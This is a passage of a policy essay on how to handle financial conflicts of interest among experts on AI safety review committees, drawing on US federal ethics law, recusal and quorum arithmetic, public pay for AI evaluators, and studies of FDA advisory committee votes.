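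Turning away shareholders also doesn't get rid of lab money. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An evaluator with three equal lab clients gets a third of its income from each. It would need seven equal clients to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10, which is hard when so few companies build frontier models. A flat rule could turn away a former engineer with $20,000 of shares and admit an analyst whose employer gets a third of its revenue from the lab, even though the analyst may be no more independent.

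### Keeping tied experts out of the lead

In the main text of their paper, Brundage and colleagues recommend that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess. A footnote limits this restriction to the lead auditor, who should also disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit only has to disclose the equity they hold. The analyst with $2 million of Anthropic stock could therefore help audit Anthropic if someone else led the work, whereas AEF-1's recusal rule would keep her off the audit altogether.

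Recent lab employees would get similar treatment. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and auditors in either direction, but if a long one would exclude too many people, they suggest hiring recent employees as subcontractors with a very specific technical remit. For example, an engineer who left OpenAI in the spring might test whether its agents can escape their restricted test environment, then give her results to a lead auditor who has never worked there. The auditors would have to justify this arrangement and disclose it prominently.

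The obvious way to evade the rule is to appoint a lead auditor who is only a front for a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rules. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, and cite research that this has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead a reason to check the work, but it adds little if the former OpenAI engineer is the only person on the team who understands the test environment.

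Charnock and colleagues call a blanket exclusion of people with prior lab connections "both impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the relevant expertise. They propose matching the safeguard to the risk. Rotating evaluators between reviews, for example, keeps them from growing too close to a lab's staff, but it also loses some of the familiarity with the lab's systems that makes embedded evaluators useful. If an organisation can't spare a second team, they suggest that colleagues who don't work inside the lab review the findings periodically.

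They expect disclosure to be particularly important, and point to accounting as an example to follow. A registered American audit firm must describe in writing any relationships that might reasonably bear on its independence, before it accepts an engagement and every year afterwards. A safety committee could collect the same information before it sees an AI model, rather than afterwards as in Illinois, and use it to decide who should sit out.

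Ball (2025) applies limits to whole organisations in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to certify labs, and a certified lab would get protection from some lawsuits over misuse of its models. Ball expects these bodies to need people from the industry, some of whom will have money in a lab. He lists three possible remedies: requiring staff to divest, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and setting a statutory maximum on the share of staff with industry experience. He doesn't specify what counts as recent or what the maximum should be.

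Ball's board rule resembles the limit on senior posts in the Center for AI Policy's first bill. His staff ratio addresses a different problem, which is that a body could make every employee sell their shares and still recruit almost entirely from two labs. A limit on the proportion of staff from labs would force it to hire some people from elsewhere.

These proposals come from three papers with overlapping authors, so they are less independent than they appear. Brundage and colleagues' paper lists Ball as an author, along with four of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, though being listed doesn't imply agreement with every claim. None of the proposed limits was designed for a committee that votes on releases. An audit has a leader who is responsible for its conclusions, but on a committee every vote usually counts the same. The closest equivalent for a committee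 would be to bar all voting members from holding equity and let shareholders do technical work, which many supporters of exclusion would accept anyway.

### How federal law handles a conflicted adviser

American law already has a procedure for admitting experts who have conflicts of interest. Suppose the Commerce Department sets up an advisory committee on frontier models and wants a researcher who owns $2 million of Anthropic stock. She would probably join as a special government employee, someone who does temporary government work for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

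Section 208 also applies to these temporary employees, and violating it is a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), advice and recommendations count as taking part in a matter, so an expert's giving up her vote would not be enough to comply.

The next step is to decide whether the committee's work would have a "direct and predictable effect" on her stock. The size of the gain or loss doesn't matter at this stage. A review of one Anthropic model would very likely meet the test, but a discussion of how to keep the economy growing would not, because it concerns everyone. An engineer who had left Anthropic and sold all his shares would usually have no financial interest to declare, but he might still have to stay out under a separate federal rule on impartiality.

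The law exempts small holdings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) sets the limits below for a matter involving a specific company, such as the review of one lab's model. The limits on shares apply to the combined holdings of the employee, her spouse and her minor children.

| Holding | Most she can hold and still take part |
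|---|---|
| Listed shares in the lab under review | $15,000 |
| Listed shares in a rival that the decision affects | $25,000, including any shares in the lab under review |
| Shares in a private lab | No exemption |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | $50,000 |
| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |

An expert on a committee writing a testing standard for all frontier labs could hold up to $25,000 of listed shares in any one lab and $50,000 across all of them.

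These limits fit lab pay badly. Someone's 160 Anthropic shares would have been worth more than the $15,000 limit at the close of the company's first day of trading and less than it at the close of the second. OpenAI is still private, so even a single share in it isn't exempt. The regulation's definition of a security doesn't mention stock options or restricted stock units, which are the usual forms of lab equity.

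The rules for funds are more useful because they answer a question that the state AI laws leave open. An adviser with $100,000 in a broad stock market fund can review Google's models, but one with $100,000 in a fund that concentrates on AI companies needs a waiver. Some funds are hard to classify, and the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance in September 2024 on when a "thematic" fund counts as concentrated in one sector.

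Another exemption covers the outside jobs of advisory committee members. A chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards affect her employer only as one of many. The exemption would help a lab's current employees less, because it doesn't cover stock in the employer. It also doesn't apply if the matter would have a distinct effect on the employer. A similar exemption for people on leave from universities doesn't cover a grant programme that only two or three universities could realistically win, because the regulation treats it as too specific. A standard that affected only three labs might also be too specific.

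Our researcher's $2 million is far above every limit, so she needs a waiver. The official who appoints her would struggle to justify an ordinary one, because he would have to find that $2 million was unlikely to affect her work.

Members of advisory committees can get a different waiver, which Congress added in 1989. The appointing official reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest. The official can acknowledge that the conflict is serious and still appoint her. The public can get a copy of the waiver on request, although the agency may withhold some details.

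This waiver is probably the best legal model for admitting tied experts, because the official has to weigh the conflict against the expertise instead of pretending the conflict is small. But the statute itself doesn't limit the size of the holding or require the official to look for an untied candidate first. Supporters of a flat rule would expect officials to use the waiver whenever a seat was hard to fill.

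The waiver also may not be available to the committees that matter most, those that can block a release, because it applies to advisory committees and these do more than advise. Their members would probably have only the ordinary waiver, which is harder to justify for a large shareholder. A legislature would have to write its own version of the test to weigh the need for an expert against the conflict on such a committee, or on one inside a developer.

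### Members without votes, and limits on numbers

A statute can also admit tied experts without giving them a vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advisory committees with non-voting members who represent a particular class, such as industry. An exemption from section 208 lets these members take part in matters that affect that class's interests. A lab's representative could sit on a safety committee on the same terms. The other members would know whose interests she represented, but she would still be present while they reached their decisions.

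If she were called as a witness, she would normally answer questions and leave before the decision-makers deliberate. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, uses expert witnesses, and its *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025) lists a clarification of their role among the changes. Calling an outside witness also has a legal advantage in the United States, because section 208 applies only to people who hold government posts.

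A witness can still mislead a committee by leaving something out. Members could ask each witness to list in advance the tests she would expect a careful reviewer to run, and then compare the lists from witnesses tied to different labs. The committee would then get some of the benefit of inside knowledge without having to trust any one person.

The EMA has tried matching its restrictions to an expert's role. When its 2015 policy took effect, Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the agency would screen each expert's declaration and assign an "interest level" to help determine what work the expert could do. Members of scientific committees faced stricter rules than people in ad-hoc expert groups, and chairs and members in lead roles faced even stricter rules. An expert who had given up a financial interest didn't have to wait before taking part.

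Since May 2025, the EMA has moved towards more uniform rules, aligning restrictions across roles and setting a single three-year cooling-off period where one applies. It no longer allows current employment, advisory roles or financial interests in medical device companies, but it still treats some interests in research organisations proportionately. A legislature that copied the older system would be adopting rules that the EMA has since simplified and, in some respects, tightened.

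The patient group EFA (2025) objected that patient representatives are few and could be excluded for also having advised drug or device companies. Supporters of admitting tied AI experts make much the same argument. EFA represents some of the people affected, and it published its objection five days after the rules took effect, so it was predicting who would be excluded.

Another option is to let tied experts vote but keep them in the minority, as the American accounting board does by reserving exactly two of its five seats for accountants. A nine-member safety committee could have at most four tied members. If approval took five votes, they could not approve a model without the vote of at least one untied member. Requiring an untied chair would also make sense, because the chair usually controls the agenda and may decide which witnesses to call.

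Limiting tied experts to a minority works less well if a few members can block a release. Suppose three votes out of nine are enough. Three members with OpenAI shares could then stop an Anthropic model without persuading anyone else. If one vote is enough, any tied member could block a release alone, even if the panel limits their number to four.

### When recusal leaves too few members

Recusal is easier at a medicines regulator than at a safety committee because the regulator deals with many more companies. Suppose a public committee has nine members and needs five of them present to make a valid decision. Six members each have a tie to one of three labs and sit out only when the committee reviews that lab.

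If each lab has ties to two members, seven people can always vote. The committee loses its quorum only if at least five of the six have ties to the lab under review. If their ties fall at random, the chance of that is:

6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 13/729, or about 1.8 per cent.

The risk rises quickly if other members are ill or travelling, or if one lab has employed more of the available experts than its rivals. The last column below assumes that each tied member has a 50 per cent chance of being tied to the lab under review.

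| Other members absent | Chance of losing the quorum, ties spread evenly | Chance of losing the quorum, half of ties to this lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| One | 10.0% | 34.4% |
| Two | 32.0% | 65.6% |

These are averages over many possible committees. Whoever appoints a real committee can count the ties beforehand and avoid choosing five people from the same lab. Recusal therefore need not stop a carefully chosen committee from meeting, but which members are left to vote is a more serious problem.

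### Shares in a rival lab

If a nine-member panel had two members tied to each of three labs, recusal would leave seven voters to review an Anthropic model. Three would have no ties, and four would be tied to Anthropic's rivals. Recusal would therefore remove the members who might gain from approving the model but leave a majority who might gain from delaying it.

A member with $5 million of OpenAI shares would gain $50,000 if delaying an Anthropic release raised OpenAI's value by 1 per cent. She could easily present her vote for delay as caution, because a vote to run more tests looks responsible whatever the motive. People are more suspicious when a shareholder votes to release her own company's model. If members had to disclose only their ties to the lab under review, her OpenAI shares would stay hidden.

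It isn't certain which way this incentive points, though. If the committee blocks Anthropic's model over a mistake only Anthropic made, OpenAI may pick up Anthropic's customers. If it blocks the model because all systems that capable are dangerous, investors may expect OpenAI's next model to be blocked too, and both companies could lose value. The OpenAI shareholder would then have a reason to vote for release. She could also have a reason to prefer one explanation of the danger over another, and her colleagues would find that bias very hard to detect.

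Under federal law, owning shares in a rival company can create a conflict of interest. In a hypothetical example from the Code of Federal Regulations, an FDA advisory committee reviews a new lung cancer drug. One member owns $20,000 of stock in the company that makes the only similar drug on the market, and that company would lose sales if the new drug were approved. She may take part because her holding is below the $25,000 limit for shares in rivals. If she held $30,000, she would need a waiver.

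The link between two AI labs is often less clear. They sell competing products, but a delay to one lab's model might not help the other if the delay is short or customers wait. The effect on the rival must be more than speculative to count under section 208, so an ethics official could reasonably decide either way. If ties to rivals count, all six tied members of the nine-member committee must sit out every review, and the remaining three are too few for a quorum. If they don't count, members with ties to Anthropic's competitors hold four of the seven votes on its model.

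A statute could let the committee meet by lowering the quorum to a majority of the members who are free to vote, but then two people could decide whether a lab may release its model. Limiting tied members to four works better, because even if all four sit out, the other five make a quorum. This is true whether or not ties to rivals count. A single illness among the five could still stop a decision, so the committee would need one or two untied substitutes.

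The limit is less useful inside a developer, because members with a tie to the company would have to sit out every review. If ties to rivals also counted, none of the four tied members would ever vote, and it would be simpler to call them as witnesses. In either setting, the legislature would still have to find at least five qualified people with no lab ties.

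## The case for hiring experts on public pay

Governments could also increase the supply of experts without lab ties by employing more of them and paying them better. On this view, it is mainly because public bodies have so few experts of their own that legislators face a hard choice between excluding lab shareholders and admitting them.

Several American policy groups want better pay for government AI experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls competitive pay "paramount" for an enlarged federal testing centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the centre to pay its scientists and engineers at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal scale. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, argues that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules together make government uncompetitive. He wrote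 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, so the idea has support across party lines.

These groups mostly want the government to understand AI better, and conflicts of interest are a side issue for them. Mahmood even counts the duty to sell shares as an obstacle to recruitment. Better pay addresses the problem of lab ties only if the people it attracts have no lab interests or give them up.

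### What the posts pay

Mahmood gives $195,200 as the 2025 limit on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy. But total pay can't exceed $250,600, so someone at the top of the scale could receive at most another $55,400, or 28 per cent of salary.

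Agencies could exceed the usual pay limits in a few ways. According to Mahmood, OPM could extend "critical position pay" to certain AI posts, allowing salaries above $250,600. The Pentagon can already hire a limited number of experts outside its normal pay range, and he suggests that Congress let other agencies hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. IFP proposes paying team leaders on special federal scales for senior scientists, which allow higher salaries than the General Schedule.

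Britain's AI Security Institute, the closest foreign counterpart to the US testing centre, tops up its civil service salaries with a technical allowance. The institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, lists five pay bands. The highest pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year in that band.

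| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US General Schedule, maximum salary | $195,200 |
| US General Schedule, maximum with bonuses | $250,600 |
| AI Security Institute, lowest advertised band | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AI Security Institute, highest advertised band | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Median software engineer at an AI company | Over $500,000 |
| Average at OpenAI's British subsidiary, including shares | About £2.3 million |

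The last two rows are hard to compare. Mahmood takes the median from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay. The median covers software engineers in general, not people who can assess a frontier model. The OpenAI average is mostly share-based pay, so a few very large grants could raise it a lot.

The American and British pay ceilings are almost the same in dollars. But Britain has built a much larger institute, so a low ceiling can't be the whole reason the American centre is small.

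### What the American centre can afford

The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. Staff have left, and the centre has no permanent head. The White House removed one director in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now standing in.

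In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding gap looks smaller there because Transformer counts about $5 million a year that the centre received from a temporary federal loan. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million a year (roughly $89 million), which is broadly consistent with both comparisons.

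The British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. If Transformer's ratio is right, the American centre has about 30. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so 30 such employees would cost $10.5 million. That is slightly more than the centre's allocation, before it buys any computing time.

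If a median software engineer at an AI company earns $500,000, matching that pay for 30 government experts would cost about $9.1 million a year more than paying them the General Schedule maximum, or $304,800 more per expert. The table also shows the cost if the gap per expert were $1 million or $2 million. The larger figure is roughly what OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded per employee in share-based pay alone.

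| Extra pay per expert | Cost for 30 experts | Compared with the current $10 million | Compared with IFP's proposed $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $304,800 | $9.1 million | 91% | 11% |
| $1 million | $30 million | 300% | 36% |
| $2 million | $60 million | 600% | 71% |

The centre can't afford any of these raises now. The $84 million budget IFP proposes would let it match median engineering pay fairly easily, but matching OpenAI's share grants would take most of the money. That figure is an advocate's estimate, though the Federation of American Scientists' range of $67 million to $155 million a year is similar.

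Congress has been reluctant to spend that much. The centre received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would raise this to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in July that the centre would eventually need nearly $100 million, but he had already withdrawn an amendment to provide it. In October, by contrast, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

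### Why some researchers accept less

Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited well on salaries far below what the labs pay. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, and its job advertisement mentions colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Indian Express reports that many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

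The advertisement lists several benefits besides money. Staff can test unreleased models, publish their work and follow research ideas without pressure to ship a product. They also have a direct line to the prime minister's office, and the institute says that talented people get to run important projects early. An advertisement is bound to make the job sound good, but few other employers can offer a researcher access to unreleased models from several competing labs.

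The institute can also hire people before they acquire a lab tie. Xander Davies, who helps lead the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. A recruit like him has no lab shares to sell and no former lab colleagues to judge, and he learns how frontier models fail by testing them. If enough people trained this way, a legislature could eventually exclude lab shareholders from a safety committee without losing as much expertise.

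That training has limits. The institute's researchers don't receive information about how labs train their top models, according to The Indian Express. They could become very good at breaking a finished model and still know little about a lab's internal monitoring. Public evaluators would need something like METR's access inside Anthropic to learn about that monitoring.

Less is known about whether people stay. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September the new post for Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and once led OpenAI's governance team. Her staying is little evidence about turnover among the engineers. The accounts of people who took a pay cut also don't show how many others refused one, and The Indian Express describes recruiting as a challenge.

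Even the small American centre has attracted Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Transformer reports that the centre has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. So low pay doesn't keep out every excellent researcher, but when some of its staff leave, a centre that can afford only about 30 people has few others to take over their work.

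Short tours of duty also make it harder to keep experts independent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that he wanted the centre to recruit people for such tours. Recruits who expected to join a lab afterwards would have a reason to keep it happy. An exit cooling-off period could counter this, but it would extend their financial sacrifice by months or years.

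### Borrowing staff from companies

A secondment lets someone work for the government temporarily and then return to her old employer. The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, mainly recruits early-career engineers for one or two years, but it also takes experienced managers on leave from technology companies. OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI are among the companies sending managers, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

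These managers don't have to sell their shares. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the launch that his agency had "run down all the various conflict issues". Rob Shriver, a former acting head of OPM, wanted to know what rules would guard against conflicts of interest, according to Defense One (2025). By the following April, Kupor would not rule out the risk of conflicts, Rogelberg reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026).

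The managers can also keep their unvested stock units, which continue to vest while they work for the government. Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids anyone but the government to pay federal employees for their government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concludes that the vesting generally doesn't break this rule, because the company granted the units earlier for work in the private sector. A benefit counts as illegal pay only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government job.

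The Justice Department assumed that the company was large, publicly traded and diversified, and did not consider start-ups. It also assumed that the company granted the units before anyone discussed the secondment, and that the employee would work on specific technology projects, have no policymaking role and stay out of any matter that affects the company. The department advised companies to make any discretionary stock awards before nominating someone, so that an award doesn't look like a reward for joining the government.

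A lab engineer on a safety committee would fit these assumptions badly. Her employer might depend almost entirely on frontier models, and she would be helping to decide whether companies could release them. Section 208 would treat her employer's financial interests as her own, even if she were on leave, because she would still be its employee. She would have to stay out of every review of her company's models, and perhaps of its rivals' models.

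The money could also exceed her public salary. Suppose she has $3 million of OpenAI stock units that vest evenly over three years, and she spends one of those years in a government job paying $195,200. About $1 million would vest that year, so roughly 84 per cent of her income would come from OpenAI. A secondment like this would leave a safety committee with most of the conflicts that public pay is supposed to remove.

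Secondments from universities and nonprofits are more promising. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow their staff and share the cost with the home institution. A professor who joins this way may have no lab shares, though the agency would still need to ask about consulting fees and research grants. IFP mentions these assignments only as a stopgap for the American centre and doesn't think they could staff even a basic version of it.

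LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that the General Services Administration formally hired participants in an older federal scheme, the U.S. Digital Corps, and sent them to work at other agencies. A government could similarly employ a permanent pool of AI experts and supply them to several safety committees, including committees inside developers. The lab would provide an office and access to its systems, but would not pay the experts or hold their jobs open. A legislature could also let licensed evaluators borrow experts from the pool, which would help small firms that couldn't match lab salaries.

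### Equity that a salary can't replace

Higher salaries do little for someone who already has a large unvested grant. Anthropic's roughly $46 billion in unvested option gains averages nearly $8.7 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Early employees probably hold far more than the average and recent ones far less, but even a tenth of the average is more than four years' pay at the top of the General Schedule.

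A government could offer a signing payment to replace what a recruit forfeits. Replacing $8.7 million of unvested gains for one person would use up most of CAISSI's annual allocation. The government would also struggle to explain to taxpayers why they should pay a lab engineer millions for leaving her job.

A higher salary would not resolve the conflict from her vested shares either. The British institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict, a choice he described to the New York Times as "expensive". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, so early holders who sold gave up gains that no civil service salary could replace.

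Better pay is more useful for recruiting graduates, academics and junior lab staff than for recruiting the early employees of a successful lab. Those recruits may be enough to fill most technical posts. Better pay would not help much if a committee needed one of the few people who designed a particular lab's safeguards.

### The politics of high pay

A public evaluator paid $500,000 would earn about twice the $250,600 maximum for the government's top executives. A politician looking for waste would soon find that salary, and a lab unhappy with a review could also point to it. Legislators might be able to defend a few such salaries for a body that decides whether dangerous models reach the public, but it would be harder while the centre only tests models and nobody has to follow its advice.

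Britain has avoided this argument by not raising its pay ceiling. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of an older advertisement from the institute, gives the same £145,000 for the top band. Since that advertisement, the base salary has risen by £5,835 and the technical allowance has fallen by the same amount. Someone in that band has gained a little pension but no take-home pay, even though lab shares have become far more valuable.

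Public pay also makes experts dependent on the government. An expert with a good salary and no shares could still fear losing her job over an unwelcome finding. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carries a report that three senior officials will move there. Critics fear that the government could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

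### Charging the labs for their own review

A levy on frontier developers would let a public body pay experts more without using taxpayers' money. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of less than 0.1 per cent would cover IFP's $84 million budget. Supporters can argue that the companies creating the risk should pay for the oversight.

The levy would bring back some dependence on the labs, because a few companies would provide nearly all of the money. Brundage and colleagues' concern about an evaluator that relies on a single client is weaker here, since a lab could not take a compulsory payment elsewhere after a bad review. But the labs could lobby together for a lower rate. And if the levy were based on their current revenue, the public body would lose money whenever it blocked a profitable model. In the $100 billion example, a decision to block a model that cost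 one lab $5 billion of revenue would reduce the levy by $4.2 million, enough to pay for 12 technical staff by IFP's estimate.

A legislature could reduce this problem by fixing the budget for several years and dividing the bill among the labs according to their past revenue. The money should go into a public fund, and no lab should be able to choose which expert it pays for. IFP's proposal for a foundation to support the centre's parent institute would be weaker on this point, because companies could donate to it voluntarily, including for fellowships. A lab that disliked a finding could stop giving.

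Another example is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which gets most of its budget from fees on listed companies and brokers, not from the accounting firms it inspects. An AI equivalent might charge large businesses that buy AI services, since they benefit from reliable reviews but don't need permission to release a model. But these businesses would be harder to identify than listed companies, and some of the largest, such as Google, also build frontier models.

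## Whether financial interests change expert votes

The best evidence on whether a financial stake changes an expert's vote comes from the advisory committees of the FDA, the American medicines regulator. Outside scientists and doctors on these committees vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. Many have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. An official reads out their declared conflicts at the start of each meeting and the votes are public, so researchers can compare members' conflicts with their votes.

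### Recounting the votes without tied members

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voter disclosed a conflict. For the 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, the researchers recounted the votes without anyone who had a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor, and none of the results changed.

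The FDA's supporters treated a recount of panel votes that left out members with financial ties as vindication. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that no result at any of the 221 meetings would have changed, but the recount covered far fewer meetings. Only 43 of those it covered had a voter with financial ties, and up to half of the votes were unanimous, so removing a few people could not have reversed those votes.

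Removing the tied members made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Lurie and colleagues treat this as evidence of a weak link between ties and votes, but the margin would often shrink without any bias. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three tied members are removed, the margin falls from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed.

The FDA then hired consultants to repeat the analysis with more data. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 votes on drugs, vaccines and devices up to March 2008. Among non-unanimous votes, excluding members with ties to a product's maker made the result less favorable to the product at 19 meetings and more favorable at 18.

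This time, seven of the 139 meetings that included a voter with financial ties would have ended differently without those voters. In six of them, excluding those voters would have created or broken a tie. The only reversal was in May 2007, when a committee voted 9–6 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. Without the members who had financial ties, the majority would have voted no, so at least four of the nine yes votes must have come from people with disclosed conflicts.

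Both samples left out the most notorious case, a 2005 meeting on three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors, because the FDA didn't class it as a meeting about a specific product. According to press and journal reports cited by Lurie and colleagues, 93 per cent of the votes from members who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the other votes. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. One meeting is weak evidence of how often financial ties change an outcome, but it shows that a rare change can affect an important decision.

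### Which ties go with favourable votes

Both studies also compared how individuals voted, and in both, members with ties to a competitor were more likely than untied members to vote for the drug, the opposite of what their financial interest would predict. In the first study, they were about 20 per cent more likely to do so. In the study by Ackerley and colleagues, they cast 95 favourable votes, when about 82 would be expected if they had voted like their untied colleagues. Members with ties to the maker cast 29, when about 34 would be expected, but that gap could easily be chance.

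The FDA concluded that its advisory committee members tend to vote against their own financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggest instead that a tie to any drug company may be a sign of a friendly attitude to the whole industry. If that is right, an OpenAI shareholder reviewing an Anthropic model might approve it too readily, rather than try to delay a rival, because she shares the labs' general view of how much testing is enough.

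In a larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, separating members with ties to one company from those with ties to several. She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote from a tied member with the odds from an untied one. The last column below converts these ratios into the probability of a favourable vote from a tied member, assuming an untied member is equally likely to vote either way.

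| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 54% |
| The maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 | 83% |

Committee members who owned a stake only in the maker also tended to vote more favourably, according to the journal's press release, Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). These members are the closest match to a former Anthropic engineer whose only lab shares are in Anthropic. The two earlier studies could have missed the effect because they had less data and included people with ties to both sides in each group.

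None of this proves that the money changed anyone's mind. A company probably invites doctors who already like its drugs onto its advisory board, so some of the large effect in the last row may come from whom it picks. People who join a lab often think its approach to safety is sound, and they might vote for its models even if they had never owned a share. The committee would lean towards the lab in either case, but making members sell their shares won't remove that bias if it comes from their outlook.

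Later work hasn't settled the question. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link using a broader one. They found stronger evidence that characteristics such as expertise drive votes. After Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts, votes for approval rose, contrary to what supporters of exclusion would expect. The law also made the committees less expert on average, which may explain the rise.

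Ties and expertise are hard to separate because companies want to hire the best specialists. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) describes a statistical model that estimates each member's skill and bias separately, which is the right approach in principle. In testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024), one researcher described a study in which he and his colleagues found no link between voting results and the ties that the FDA handles under the separate federal rule on impartiality. The study was too small to be very reassuring.

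Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. But many of them were there because of the company. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a drug's maker flew a speaker to a meeting. A safety committee that wants to hear experts with financial ties as witnesses should therefore choose them itself.

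Overall, an exclusive tie to one company probably does go with somewhat more favourable votes. The evidence that the tie causes them is weaker.

### Why biased votes rarely change the result

Suppose two members of a nine-person committee have ties to the company and both vote yes. If the committee approves the product 7–2, it would still pass 5–2 without their votes. If the vote is 5–4, the product would fail 3–4 without them. Their votes change the result in the second case only because the other members are closely divided.

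The next table applies Pham-Kanter's odds ratios to a hypothetical nine-member committee. Each member without financial ties is equally likely to vote for or against approval, all members vote independently, and approval requires five votes.

| Members tied only to the company | Chance of approval, odds ratio 1.49 | Chance of approval, odds ratio 4.97 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 53% | 59% |
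| Four | 61% | 84% |

With the smaller bias, one tied member raises the chance of approval by about 2.7 percentage points. In Lurie and colleagues' recount, only 22 meetings had a voter with a tie to the drug's maker. Even if all 22 votes had been this close, one such member at each meeting would have changed an average of 0.6 results in total. The recount found that no result changed, which is about what we would expect whether or not tied members were biased.

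Drug committees also have few tied members. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's data, about 13 per cent of members had a reported conflict. A safety committee that drew on former lab staff could have many more. If four of its nine members owned shares in the lab under review and none of them stepped aside, the smaller bias would raise the chance of approval by 11 percentage points on an evenly balanced question. So conflicts could change the result more often on a committee where nearly half the members have the same tie, even if they have rarely done so on drug committees.

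Recounting the votes without tied members also can't show whether those members persuaded others. If a tied member convinces two colleagues during the discussion, their votes still count after hers is removed. Lurie and colleagues tested for this indirectly by checking whether committees with a higher proportion of tied members voted more favourably, and found no relationship.

### Hidden ties and later payments

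These studies depend on the ties members disclosed. If some members who reported no ties also took company money, the two groups were more alike than they looked, and the comparison would tend to understate any bias.

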